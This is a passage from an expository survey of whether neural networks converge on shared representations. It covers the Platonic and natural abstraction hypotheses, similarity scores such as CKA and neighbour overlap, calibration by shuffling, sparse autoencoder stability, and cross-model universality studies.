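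Long extrapolations also magnify small errors in an exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues tested usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. If 100 million tokens of text make a context of 30 tokens usable, then with the WikiText value of β, 10 trillion tokens would extend it to about 14,000. But the values at either end of the error range give about 6,000 and 48,000, and these figures ignore the change in the power beyond 32 tokens.

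Rates for one learner may not apply to another. In artificial languages, convolutional networks have done better than this theory allows, because they reuse what they learn at one position at all the others. Cagnetta and colleagues take this as a hint that better learners of real language may also exist.

In the random hierarchy model, the amount of data a learner needs depends on an exponent that nobody has measured, the number of levels in the data's hierarchy. The 2023 paper estimates that CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, should take between about 1,000 and 30,000 images to learn, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol. Modern networks do need a number of images in this range. But with four levels, the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000, and it is hard to justify assuming three levels rather than four for photographs.

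## Measuring agreement between networks on a finite sample

In the gearbox example, each PCA learner's estimate is a direction in the same space of sensor readings, so we can measure the angle between them. Trained networks are harder to compare, because neuron 5 in one network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations (the internal numbers) at a layer of each, and calculate a score for how similar the two sets of activations are.

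In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compare two networks without matching their neurons. They measure how similarly each network represents each pair of inputs, then compare the two resulting tables of similarities. If both networks represent photographs 1 and 2 similarly and photograph 3 differently, they agree about these photographs whichever neurons they use.

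### Two scores

The score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), takes four steps:

1. Subtract each neuron's average over the inputs from its activations.
2. For every pair of inputs, multiply their two lists of activations entry by entry and add the products. The result is large if the network treats the inputs as alike, and negative if it places them on opposite sides of the average.
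3. Multiply each number in one network's table by the matching number in the other's, and add up the results.
4. Add up the squares of the numbers in each table, multiply the two sums, and take the square root. Divide the total from step 3 by this. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

The second score, *neighbour overlap*, depends on which inputs are closest to each other, not on how similar they are. For each input, we list the k other inputs closest to it in each network and find the proportion that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these proportions.

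Suppose two networks each represent a photograph by a single number.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | −11 | −11 |
| Cat 2 | −9 | −9 |
| Car 1 | −1 | 9 |
| Car 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Ship 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Ship 2 | 11 | 1 |

In both networks, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other one of the same kind, so the neighbour overlap for k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.26 because the overall arrangement of the photographs differs. The entry for the two cats is 99 in both tables, but the entry for the first cat and the first car is 11 in A and −99 in B. Over all 36 entries, the products of matching entries add up to 42,436 and the squares in each table add up to 164,836. CKA is the first sum divided by the second.

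Neither score changes if we rotate a representation or multiply it by a constant. Speed and temperature would therefore score 1 against the rotated pair u and v, so neither score can test claim 1b, which excludes blends like u and v.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used neighbour overlap to compare 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did best on a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

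Huh and colleagues inferred that networks with different objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and captions are both projections of the same events, and networks that learn well from either come to represent the probabilities of those events. The idea is called the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task a network must perform rules out some representations, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists.

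The inference goes well beyond the measurements, which show a trend in a score on a finite set of inputs. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish a modest reading, that models learn similar statistics, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that alignment scores can't establish the strong reading because they don't determine what an internal state represents. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and to the pattern of light that a dog reflects. To decide which of these the state represents, they recommend studying how the rest of the network uses it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the underlying reality in the hypothesis is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

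The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns particular small summaries, such as the speed of a gear, while the Platonic hypothesis concerns a network's whole arrangement of its inputs. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises the Platonic version as one latent space from which a separate function generates each kind of observation. Such a latent trivially mediates between the observations because it determines all of them, but it need not be redundant. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. A latent that includes colour can't be recovered from touch alone, so it is not a natural latent between touch and sight.

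A high score also doesn't show that two networks share a natural latent. Two networks that copied their inputs would score 1 on both measures without summarising anything. Networks that do share a natural latent can still score low. Suppose that each of two networks stores the gear's speed along with nine quantities of its own, and that all these quantities are independent and have equal variance. Even with unlimited test inputs, CKA would be only 0.1, although both networks represent speed perfectly.

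### Fewer inputs than dimensions

Another way to compare two networks is to look for a linear map that turns one's activations into the other's. Roeder and colleagues' theorem about networks with identical predictions uses this kind of equivalence. But with too few inputs, such a map exists between almost any two representations.

Suppose both networks have 1,000 neurons in the chosen layer and we test them on 500 inputs. To predict one neuron of network A from network B, we need 1,000 weights, one for each of B's neurons. Each input gives one equation that the weights must satisfy, so there are 500 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Unless some of the equations are redundant, they have infinitely many exact solutions. The same is true for each of A's other neurons. The fit would still be perfect if we replaced A's activations with random numbers.

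Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no invertible linear change to a representation affects a score, the score is the same for every representation with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. We can expose the problem by fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others, because a map fitted to random numbers would not predict the random numbers for new inputs.

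CKA is sensitive to some linear changes, but it also gives unrelated networks a positive score. The table shows the approximate scores to expect when each set of activations consists of 1,000 independent random numbers per input.

| Test inputs | Variance that a linear map explains | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.001 |
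| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level than CKA, and that level depends only on the number of neighbours k and the number of inputs. CKA's chance level also rises with network width, so comparing small and large networks on the same inputs can show a spurious upward trend in agreement.

More inputs would reduce these errors but wouldn't settle which differences between representations should count. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim of convergence has no definite truth value until someone specifies those differences. They treat the changes to ignore as a *group*, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If the group includes every invertible linear map, convergence on a small sample is nearly trivial. If it includes only changes that preserve all distances exactly,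 models with different widths and objectives will generally not count as converging. Most existing tests lie in between and allow rotation and overall rescaling, but that choice comes from the score, not the hypothesis.

Yao and colleagues add that the claim also needs a stated distribution of inputs. The definition of an empirical abstraction includes both choices.

### Calibration by shuffling

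Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested how much of the reported convergence could be due to chance. They found that depth, like width, can inflate scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 such pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be almost three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but deeper networks still have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

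Their correction works as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each caption goes with a random picture. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold that the shuffled result exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time.
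5. Subtract the threshold from the original score, and divide by one minus the threshold. Replace a negative result with zero.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. It can lower the higher of two raw scores below the other if their thresholds differ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.38, while a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The ratio of width to number of inputs went as high as 8. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Another score, which uses only short distances but compares their actual sizes, showed no agreement after calibration.

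Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks are coming to agree on which inputs are near each other. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks that agree on the whole arrangement must also agree on neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but they found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA as the models grew, and several other global scores behaved similarly.

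### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA uses the whole arrangement of inputs and depends on the sizes of their similarities, while neighbour overlap uses only close inputs and does not depend on those sizes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which difference matters.

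For a global score that ignores sizes, they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the proportion of these that appear in both networks' trees. In all of the same 204 pairs of models, the trees shared more links than chance would explain. After calibration, this score generally rose with the models' capacity, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

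You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks.

| Weight of a link whose length differs by 1% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.91 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.37 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement fell at nearly the same rate for both scores, and its upward trend with model capacity flattened. You et al. concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. The flattening is more informative than the fall, which is weak evidence for this conclusion because a rule that removes almost two thirds of a link's weight for a 1 per cent difference would reduce nearly any real agreement.

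### The reply of October 2026

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links overlapped more than chance would predict in at least 93 per cent of pairs, which suggests some shared global structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

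Their objection to the Aristotelian result concerns the highest score over all layers. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because it depends on a layer's *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions its activations spread over. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that matched best before shuffling.

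For example, suppose a small network's best layer scores 0.50 and the chance level is 0.10 at every layer. With the chance level as the threshold, the calibrated score is 0.44. A larger network's best layer scores 0.60, also with a chance level of 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum then gives 0.33, so agreement appears to fall with size. Calibrating only the best layers would give the larger network 0.56, so agreement would appear to rise.

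Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score, averaged over 17 vision models. A value of 1 means that larger models always scored higher.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
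| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It kept the trend in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. Shi and colleagues could forecast the thresholds from each network's activations alone. For Pythia, these forecasts were enough to predict which of two calibrated scores would be higher in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, larger models still tended to score higher in all four families.

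This is good evidence that the calibration method can remove the global trend, but it does not establish that global agreement is growing. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, and three sizes fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem in the example above. Shi and colleagues predicted that it would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed, to −0.88.

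Shuffling the maximum is also a valid test of whether any pair of layers agrees more than expected by chance. The difficulty arises when researchers use the calibrated scores to compare networks of different sizes.

Even the local trend depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Shi and colleagues measured the trend in the middle layer of BLOOMZ models after subtracting the average shuffled score. When they first clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trend was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, it was −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

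### The number of test inputs

Researchers also disagree about what happens to neighbour overlap as the test set grows. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses unless k grows in proportion to the test set. The paper concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

Shi and colleagues saw the same fall with captioned photographs from the COCO collection. With k = 10, the median overlap dropped from 0.091 on 256 photographs to 0.0085 on 16,384. This means the two models went from agreeing on about one of each photograph's ten neighbours to agreeing on about one neighbour for every twelve photographs. The chance level fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about fourteen times.

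This is partly because the ten nearest photographs out of 16,384 are much closer than the ten nearest out of 256, so the larger test requires agreement on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues kept k at a fixed proportion of the test set, the results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 per cent. We therefore also need to specify how the limit is taken in the number of test inputs. As that number goes to infinity, the overlap might go to zero if k is fixed but settle at a positive value if k is a fixed proportion of the test set.

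As of October 2026, the studies agree that neighbour overlap rises with model ability on the standard set of 1,024 captioned pictures, at least with the original preparation of the activations. They also agree that calibration does not remove this trend. They disagree about the global arrangement, and Shi and colleagues consider that question open. The language models central to the dispute date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

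### Agreement with unlimited training data

More test inputs make a score more accurate but do not make the networks more alike. Shi and colleagues also used two simplified learners to study the effect of more training data.

A linear autoencoder compresses each input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. We can stretch or blend the compressed numbers without changing the output if we make a matching change to the second matrix. In an idealised form of gradual training, the starting weights determine how far the representation is stretched, even with unlimited data, so two runs almost surely have a CKA below 1.

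In experiments with training close to this ideal, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did with unlimited data. But with 4,096 examples or more, the runs reliably kept the same information, up to a linear map. When training included a penalty on large weights, the runs also reliably agreed as measured by CKA at these sample sizes. In this case, a low CKA reflects how the networks were trained rather than a difference in the information they kept.

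The other learners use contrastive objectives, which place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a small artificial world, learners with two different objectives of this kind eventually agree on the order of all the distances but never on their relative sizes. Agreement on the order can take a lot of data. None of 96 pairs of learners ordered the distances among eight inputs the same way with up to about 270 million training examples, but 94 did with about 17 billion.

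The prediction failed for real image networks, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even about which images were neighbours.

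## Whether agreement comes from the world or from shared training data

When networks agree beyond chance, a similarity score does not show why. They may have found the same structure in the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. They may have trained on overlapping data, much of which people made or selected. Or they may have similar architectures and optimisers that favour the same solutions on almost any data. All three explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results when one factor changes and the others stay fixed.

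| What differs between the two networks | If agreement comes from the world | If it comes from shared data | If it comes from similar learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Architecture, objective or optimiser | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| How the data were selected and recorded | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| The part of the world that the data describe | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

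Retraining a model with a different random seed shows how much agreement there is to explain, but not whether it comes from the world or from shared training data. Distinguishing the two requires models trained on data selected and recorded in different ways. Such data are hard to get because people built the instruments and chose most of the examples. Two halves of one photograph collection are not enough, because the same selection habits shaped both.

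### Two runs on identical data

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for splitting a language model's activations into features that people can interpret. It is trained to reconstruct each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. Many researchers hoped that these dictionaries would reveal the features a model actually uses. If they did, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features.

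Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. They matched the features of the two autoencoders separately for each kind of direction, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, far higher than chance would produce.

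Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. A larger pair, with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest available match in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses some meaningful features.

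The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older design of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

These autoencoders had the same architecture and the same data, so none of the three explanations predicts such a large disagreement. It arises because training can settle on many different solutions. This does not show that language models themselves have different concepts, since autoencoders trained on two models that shared every abstraction would still learn different features. But nobody can test claim 1b, that the abstractions in use form a discrete set, by treating the features in a single dictionary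 as that set.

### Changing the architecture and the objective

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models with a wide range of architectures, objectives and training data. Their method looks for separate shared quantities, not just similar overall arrangements:

1. Show every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the activations in the layer before the output.
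2. For each model, make a table of how similar it represents each pair of photographs as being, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Summarise the table with 50 *dimensions*. Each dimension gives every photograph a loading of zero or more. Multiplying two photographs' loadings on each dimension and adding the products should approximately reproduce their similarity.
4. Pair the dimensions of every two models one to one, and measure how closely the loadings match.
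5. Average each dimension's matches with the other 161 models, and correct for chance by shuffling the photographs. The result is its *universality*, which is near 0 for chance agreement and would be 1 for a dimension that recurs perfectly everywhere.

The ban on negative loadings makes it harder to blend dimensions. Suppose one photograph loads only on "animal" and another only on "red". Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees would leave the similarities unchanged but give one photograph a negative loading, so the ban rules out this rotation. CKA cannot distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. However, because the method favors unblended dimensions, finding them does not show that the networks represent the quantities separately.

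Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model typically gave a match of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions matched across models only about two thirds as well as the method allows. Most models had both widely shared and highly specific dimensions.

The researchers then asked people to look at the photographs with the highest loadings on 1,059 of the dimensions. People found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs at least partly by what they showed, such as animals or food. However, the model-specific dimensions contributed on average about as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones.

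Among 64 models trained on the same collection of labelled photographs, Mahner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between four architectures: convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs. But one group had only six models and another only three, and architecture could account for anywhere from none to 29 per cent of the variation. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so architecture alone does not produce the shared dimensions.

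The objective had a clearer effect. In a set of 25 networks that shared an architecture and training images but had each learned a different task, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise had the fewest. Among the 23 networks that the researchers could group, the type of task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in universality. Even the best group averaged only about 0.12 for universality, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. These results are consistent with Mahner and colleagues' conclusion that no single design choice explains universality, but they also show that the wrong objective can prevent much of it.

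Universality was not correlated with a model's size or its accuracy at classifying photographs. This is some evidence against the view that networks converge as they get better, although the result is about individual dimensions, not the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues measured.

Differences in architecture may also be smaller than they look. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that universal phenomena have become more common as practitioners have scaled up their networks and converged on best practices. A convolutional network and a transformer can still share an optimiser, image preprocessing and techniques that worked in earlier networks.

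### Changing the training data

In the same study, six models trained on the standard ImageNet collection and six trained on a much larger version had similar universality. Seven models with the same architecture and objective but trained on different web-scale datasets also had unusually similar scores. In a separate comparison of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

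A narrow collection therefore seems to produce fewer shared dimensions, but replacing one broad web collection with another makes little difference. Either the world or shared training data could explain this, because all seven web collections describe the same world and consist of pictures that people took, chose to publish and described in words.

Mahner and colleagues favour the world as the source of the agreement, partly because of evidence from brains. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The macaques had not learned to see from captioned web photographs, so shared training data cannot fully explain their similarity to the models.

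But macaques are primates with a visual system much like ours, and the test photographs showed objects from human life. The match with human judgements is weaker evidence still, because a network trained on what people photograph and label should come to group things as people do. When other researchers trained nine models further to match human judgements, universality rose in eight of them. That result is consistent with agreement coming either from the world or from shared training data. Mahner and colleagues caution that most of their models were built for tasks people find useful, and that they have not yet tested images with little human relevance.

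Sharing an architecture does not guarantee agreement. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) cites experiments by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which two models trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment. This is evidence that similarity between learners is not enough to explain agreement, but it doesn't show whether agreement comes from the world or from shared training data, since both explanations predict this result.

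### Agreement on differently transformed data

Two datasets can look different and still carry the same information. For example, one network might receive ordinary photographs and another the same photographs with their pixels mixed by a fixed, reversible rule. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) presents a theorem under which two such networks end up with perfectly aligned representations.

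The theorem concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear steps. Fixed matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network. The underlying inputs x have labels y = Vx + ε, where V is a matrix and ε is noise independent of x. One network receives Z_A x and the other receives Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are any invertible matrices, but both receive the same labels. At the end point the theorem describes, every hidden layer of one network equals every hidden layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale, so their CKA would be exactly 1.

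This is surprising because most solutions that fit the data perfectly well are not aligned. The result depends on a side effect of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training, which adjusts the weights in small steps based on a few examples at a time. To a first approximation, using steps of finite size has the same effect as adding a small penalty on the size of the gradients, the slopes that determine each step. The proof works as follows:

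1. At the best fit, each network's layers together compute V exactly, after undoing the transformation of the inputs. Only the label noise remains as error.
2. One layer can stretch its output in some direction if the next layer undoes the stretch. The fit stays the same, but the gradients of the two layers change in opposite ways.
3. The penalty is smallest when the gradients of the two layers balance, and this determines the stretch.
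4. Because the remaining error is independent of the input, the balanced representation depends only on V, the spread of x and the noise. Z_A and Z_B cancel out.

For example, let x be a gearbox's speed and temperature, scaled so that they vary equally and independently. The labels are copies of both with equal noise added. Two networks, A and B, each have one hidden layer. A receives x as it is, while B receives temperature in a unit that makes its numbers 100 times as large. The gradient penalty leads both networks to represent speed and temperature at the same scale, so the CKA between their hidden layers is 1. If training instead favours small weights, B's hidden layer stretches temperature by a factor of ten relative to speed, and CKA falls to 0.71.

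Ziyin and Chuang list six departures from the theorem's assumptions that break perfect alignment.

| Departure | Why alignment fails |
|---|---|
| A penalty on large weights (weight decay) | The hidden layers then depend on how the inputs were transformed |
| Infinitely small training steps | The gradient penalty disappears, and the starting weights leave a permanent trace |
| Different transformations of the labels | The balance between gradients depends on the labels |
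| Extra information in one dataset that helps predict its labels | The other network has nothing to match it |
| Training that stops at a worse solution | That network computes only part of V |
| A balanced solution that is too steep | Steps of finite size cannot settle there |

Weight decay had the opposite effect in the autoencoders that Shi and colleagues trained, where it made separate runs agree. The results are compatible because those runs used the same data, so removing the influence of the starting weights was enough for agreement. In the theorem, the two networks receive data in different forms, and weight decay preserves the influence of that difference.

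Ziyin and colleagues report that, in experiments on randomly transformed MNIST digits, two six-layer networks became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers, whether the networks were linear or had a nonlinear step between layers. The theorem does not prove that training always reaches the solution it describes.

The theorem is mixed evidence about where agreement comes from. Networks can agree even when their inputs look nothing alike, so agreement does not require shared files. But many representations fit these data equally well, and the optimiser selects one of them. The labels, which people chose in many real datasets, also matter more than the inputs. Transforming the inputs leaves the representation unchanged, but transforming the labels generally changes it. Ziyin and Chuang say that nobody has yet confirmed this prediction by experiment.

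### The human source of the data

In a broader version of the shared-data explanation, networks agree because their data all reflect the human point of view. Cameras record the wavelengths people can see, microphones record the frequencies people can hear, and people decide what to photograph, record and write about. A vision model and a language model may both learn about cars because people photograph and describe cars. On this view, Wikipedia, ImageNet and large web collections are different samples of one human-made source, and networks trained on data about galaxies or protein folding might form concepts with no counterpart in everyday life.

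Some sceptics extend the argument to physics. The entropy of a gas depends on the number of molecular arrangements that look the same from outside. To count them, an observer has to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and classical physics does not fix their size. If the observer chooses the size, the abstraction depends partly on the observer. But for a fixed amount of an ordinary gas, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every state. Predictions about temperature and pressure therefore stay the same, which weakens the example.

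Sceptics have also suggested that networks agree mainly on simple image features such as edges, which have a nearly optimal encoding. The study of 162 models weakens that suggestion, because the dimensions its models shared were mostly about kinds of object. The argument about shared training data is harder to answer, because people also photograph and name kinds of object, so the shared dimensions may reflect those choices.

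If the broader version is right, agreement between current networks is real and may be useful for interpretability, but we could not safely assume that it will continue in systems that gather their own data with unfamiliar instruments.

### Whether the observer decides

The 2024 essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. It also argues that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away most disagreements between systems that might count against it. For example, they can say that a system lacks the concept "blue" because its camera is black-and-white, or that a tarantula that has attended lectures on Bulgarian history lacks the concept "Bulgaria" because of its brain.

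Its main example is a game on a board of 6 × 6 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for every square, but a short program would use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". Another player scores points for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle. If it must also be a short program, it will probably use "rim" and "middle" instead. The two players have the same world, view of it and memory limits, but their different goals give them different abstractions.

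The essay concludes that a defensible version of the hypothesis would require systems to have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. At the extreme, the hypothesis would be reduced to the claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

One commenter answered that if both players used the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's categories in order to predict its moves. This argument works well for worlds that contain other agents, but the categories are then part of the world only because someone is already using them.

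Wentworth accepted only the requirement of a similar environment. He thought systems with different senses could still converge, although they would need greater capabilities. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but these became useful abstractions as human technology improved. He also said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals and constraints do not converge, provided that their goals reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. Less capable systems may use different subsets of the natural abstractions, but should not use a continuous range of blends.

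By this standard, the board game is a poor test because neither player needs general abilities. The condition also gives defenders another way to explain away a failure, unless someone specifies beforehand how general a system has to be.

### The argument from cost

In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says that a system without natural abstractions could model the world correctly by simulating it at the quantum level, but it would need exponentially more computation, or it might instead need an enormous amount of data. Another system could use a mistaken abstraction that takes little computation, but it would make bad predictions. He expects reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient to use natural abstractions.

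Limits on data, memory and computation create the pressure to abstract. With unlimited memory, the first player in the board game has no reason to think of the board in halves, because it can play just as well using a separate rule for every square. With unlimited examples, it can also learn all those rules. A theory without these limits therefore leaves out the pressure to abstract.

We can calculate how much data a simplified version of the game requires. Suppose each example shows the correct colour for one randomly chosen square.

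| Learner | Average number of examples needed, 36 squares | Average number needed, 360,000 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Learns every square separately | About 150 | About 4.8 million |
| Already divides the board into halves | 3 | 3 |

The gap grows with the size of the world, as Wentworth's argument requires, but here the growth is roughly proportional to the number of squares, not exponential. The gap between deep and two-layer networks in the random hierarchy model is a more realistic case.

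But the table also shows a weakness in the argument. The second learner needs only three examples because it starts with the right division. A learner that starts with "rim" and "middle" cannot win the first game with that division, however many examples it gets. An abstraction is efficient only for a particular learner and set of predictions. The hypothesis requires the same abstractions to be efficient for many different learners with many different goals, and the argument from efficiency does not establish this.

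Researchers could test it on learners that are free to use an abstraction and others that are prevented from using it:

1. Choose a task and a required accuracy on new examples, such as predicting a gearbox's output to within 1 per cent.
2. Train ordinary networks of several architectures on increasing amounts of data, and record how much each needs.
3. Train matching networks with an added penalty whenever a simple readout can recover the proposed abstraction, such as speed, from their activations.
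4. Apply an equally strong penalty to an arbitrary quantity in a third group, to measure the cost of the penalty itself.
5. Repeat with larger gearboxes and with different prediction tasks.

If the claim is right, networks deprived of speed will need far more data or computation to reach the same accuracy, and the gap will widen as the gearboxes get larger. Researchers should first define "far more", for instance as at least ten times as much. If the deprived networks do just as well with the same resources, speed is not the efficient route it was argued to be. A network might avoid the penalty by storing speed in an encrypted form that the readout can't detect, so researchers would also have to search for it with stronger readouts.

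The argument also implies that, among equally accurate networks, those with barely enough memory should agree more than those with plenty to spare, because fewer alternatives fit in their memory. This could conflict with the idea that larger networks converge, but the two can be compatible if even the largest networks are tiny compared with the world they have to model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

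The most informative experiment would vary the world, the recording of the data and the learner independently. This is easiest in a simulation, where researchers control the world itself:

1. *Worlds.* Simulate two kinds of gearbox. In one, the output depends on the gear's speed. In the other, it depends on vibration and not on speed, although sensors can detect both.
2. *Recordings.* For one dataset, let people aim cameras and choose which runs to keep. For the other, place heat and sound sensors at random and keep every run. Record the test runs with both, so that every network can receive its own version of the same events.
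3. *Learners.* Use two families with different architectures, objectives and optimisers, and train 20 seeds of each.
4. *Measurement.* Look for separate quantities, such as speed, with a test that rejects blends. Fix the test and its threshold in advance, and repeat everything at several sample sizes.

The two most important comparisons are between networks that share a world but have different recordings and learners, and between networks from different worlds that use the same methods of recording and learning.

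| Same world, everything else different | Different worlds, everything else the same | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Low agreement | The networks found structure in the world |
| Low agreement | High agreement | The recordings or the learners impose the abstraction |
| High agreement | High agreement | The test is too lenient, or it detects something that both worlds contain |
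| Low agreement | Low agreement | Networks agree only when almost everything about them matches |

If the recordings or the learners impose the abstraction, changing one of them at a time would show which. That outcome would support *Abstractions are not Natural* only if researchers confirmed that both sets of sensors carry enough information to recover speed, since a network cannot learn what its sensors don't detect. They would also have to show that agreement stays low as the samples grow, because one of the learners might need more data.

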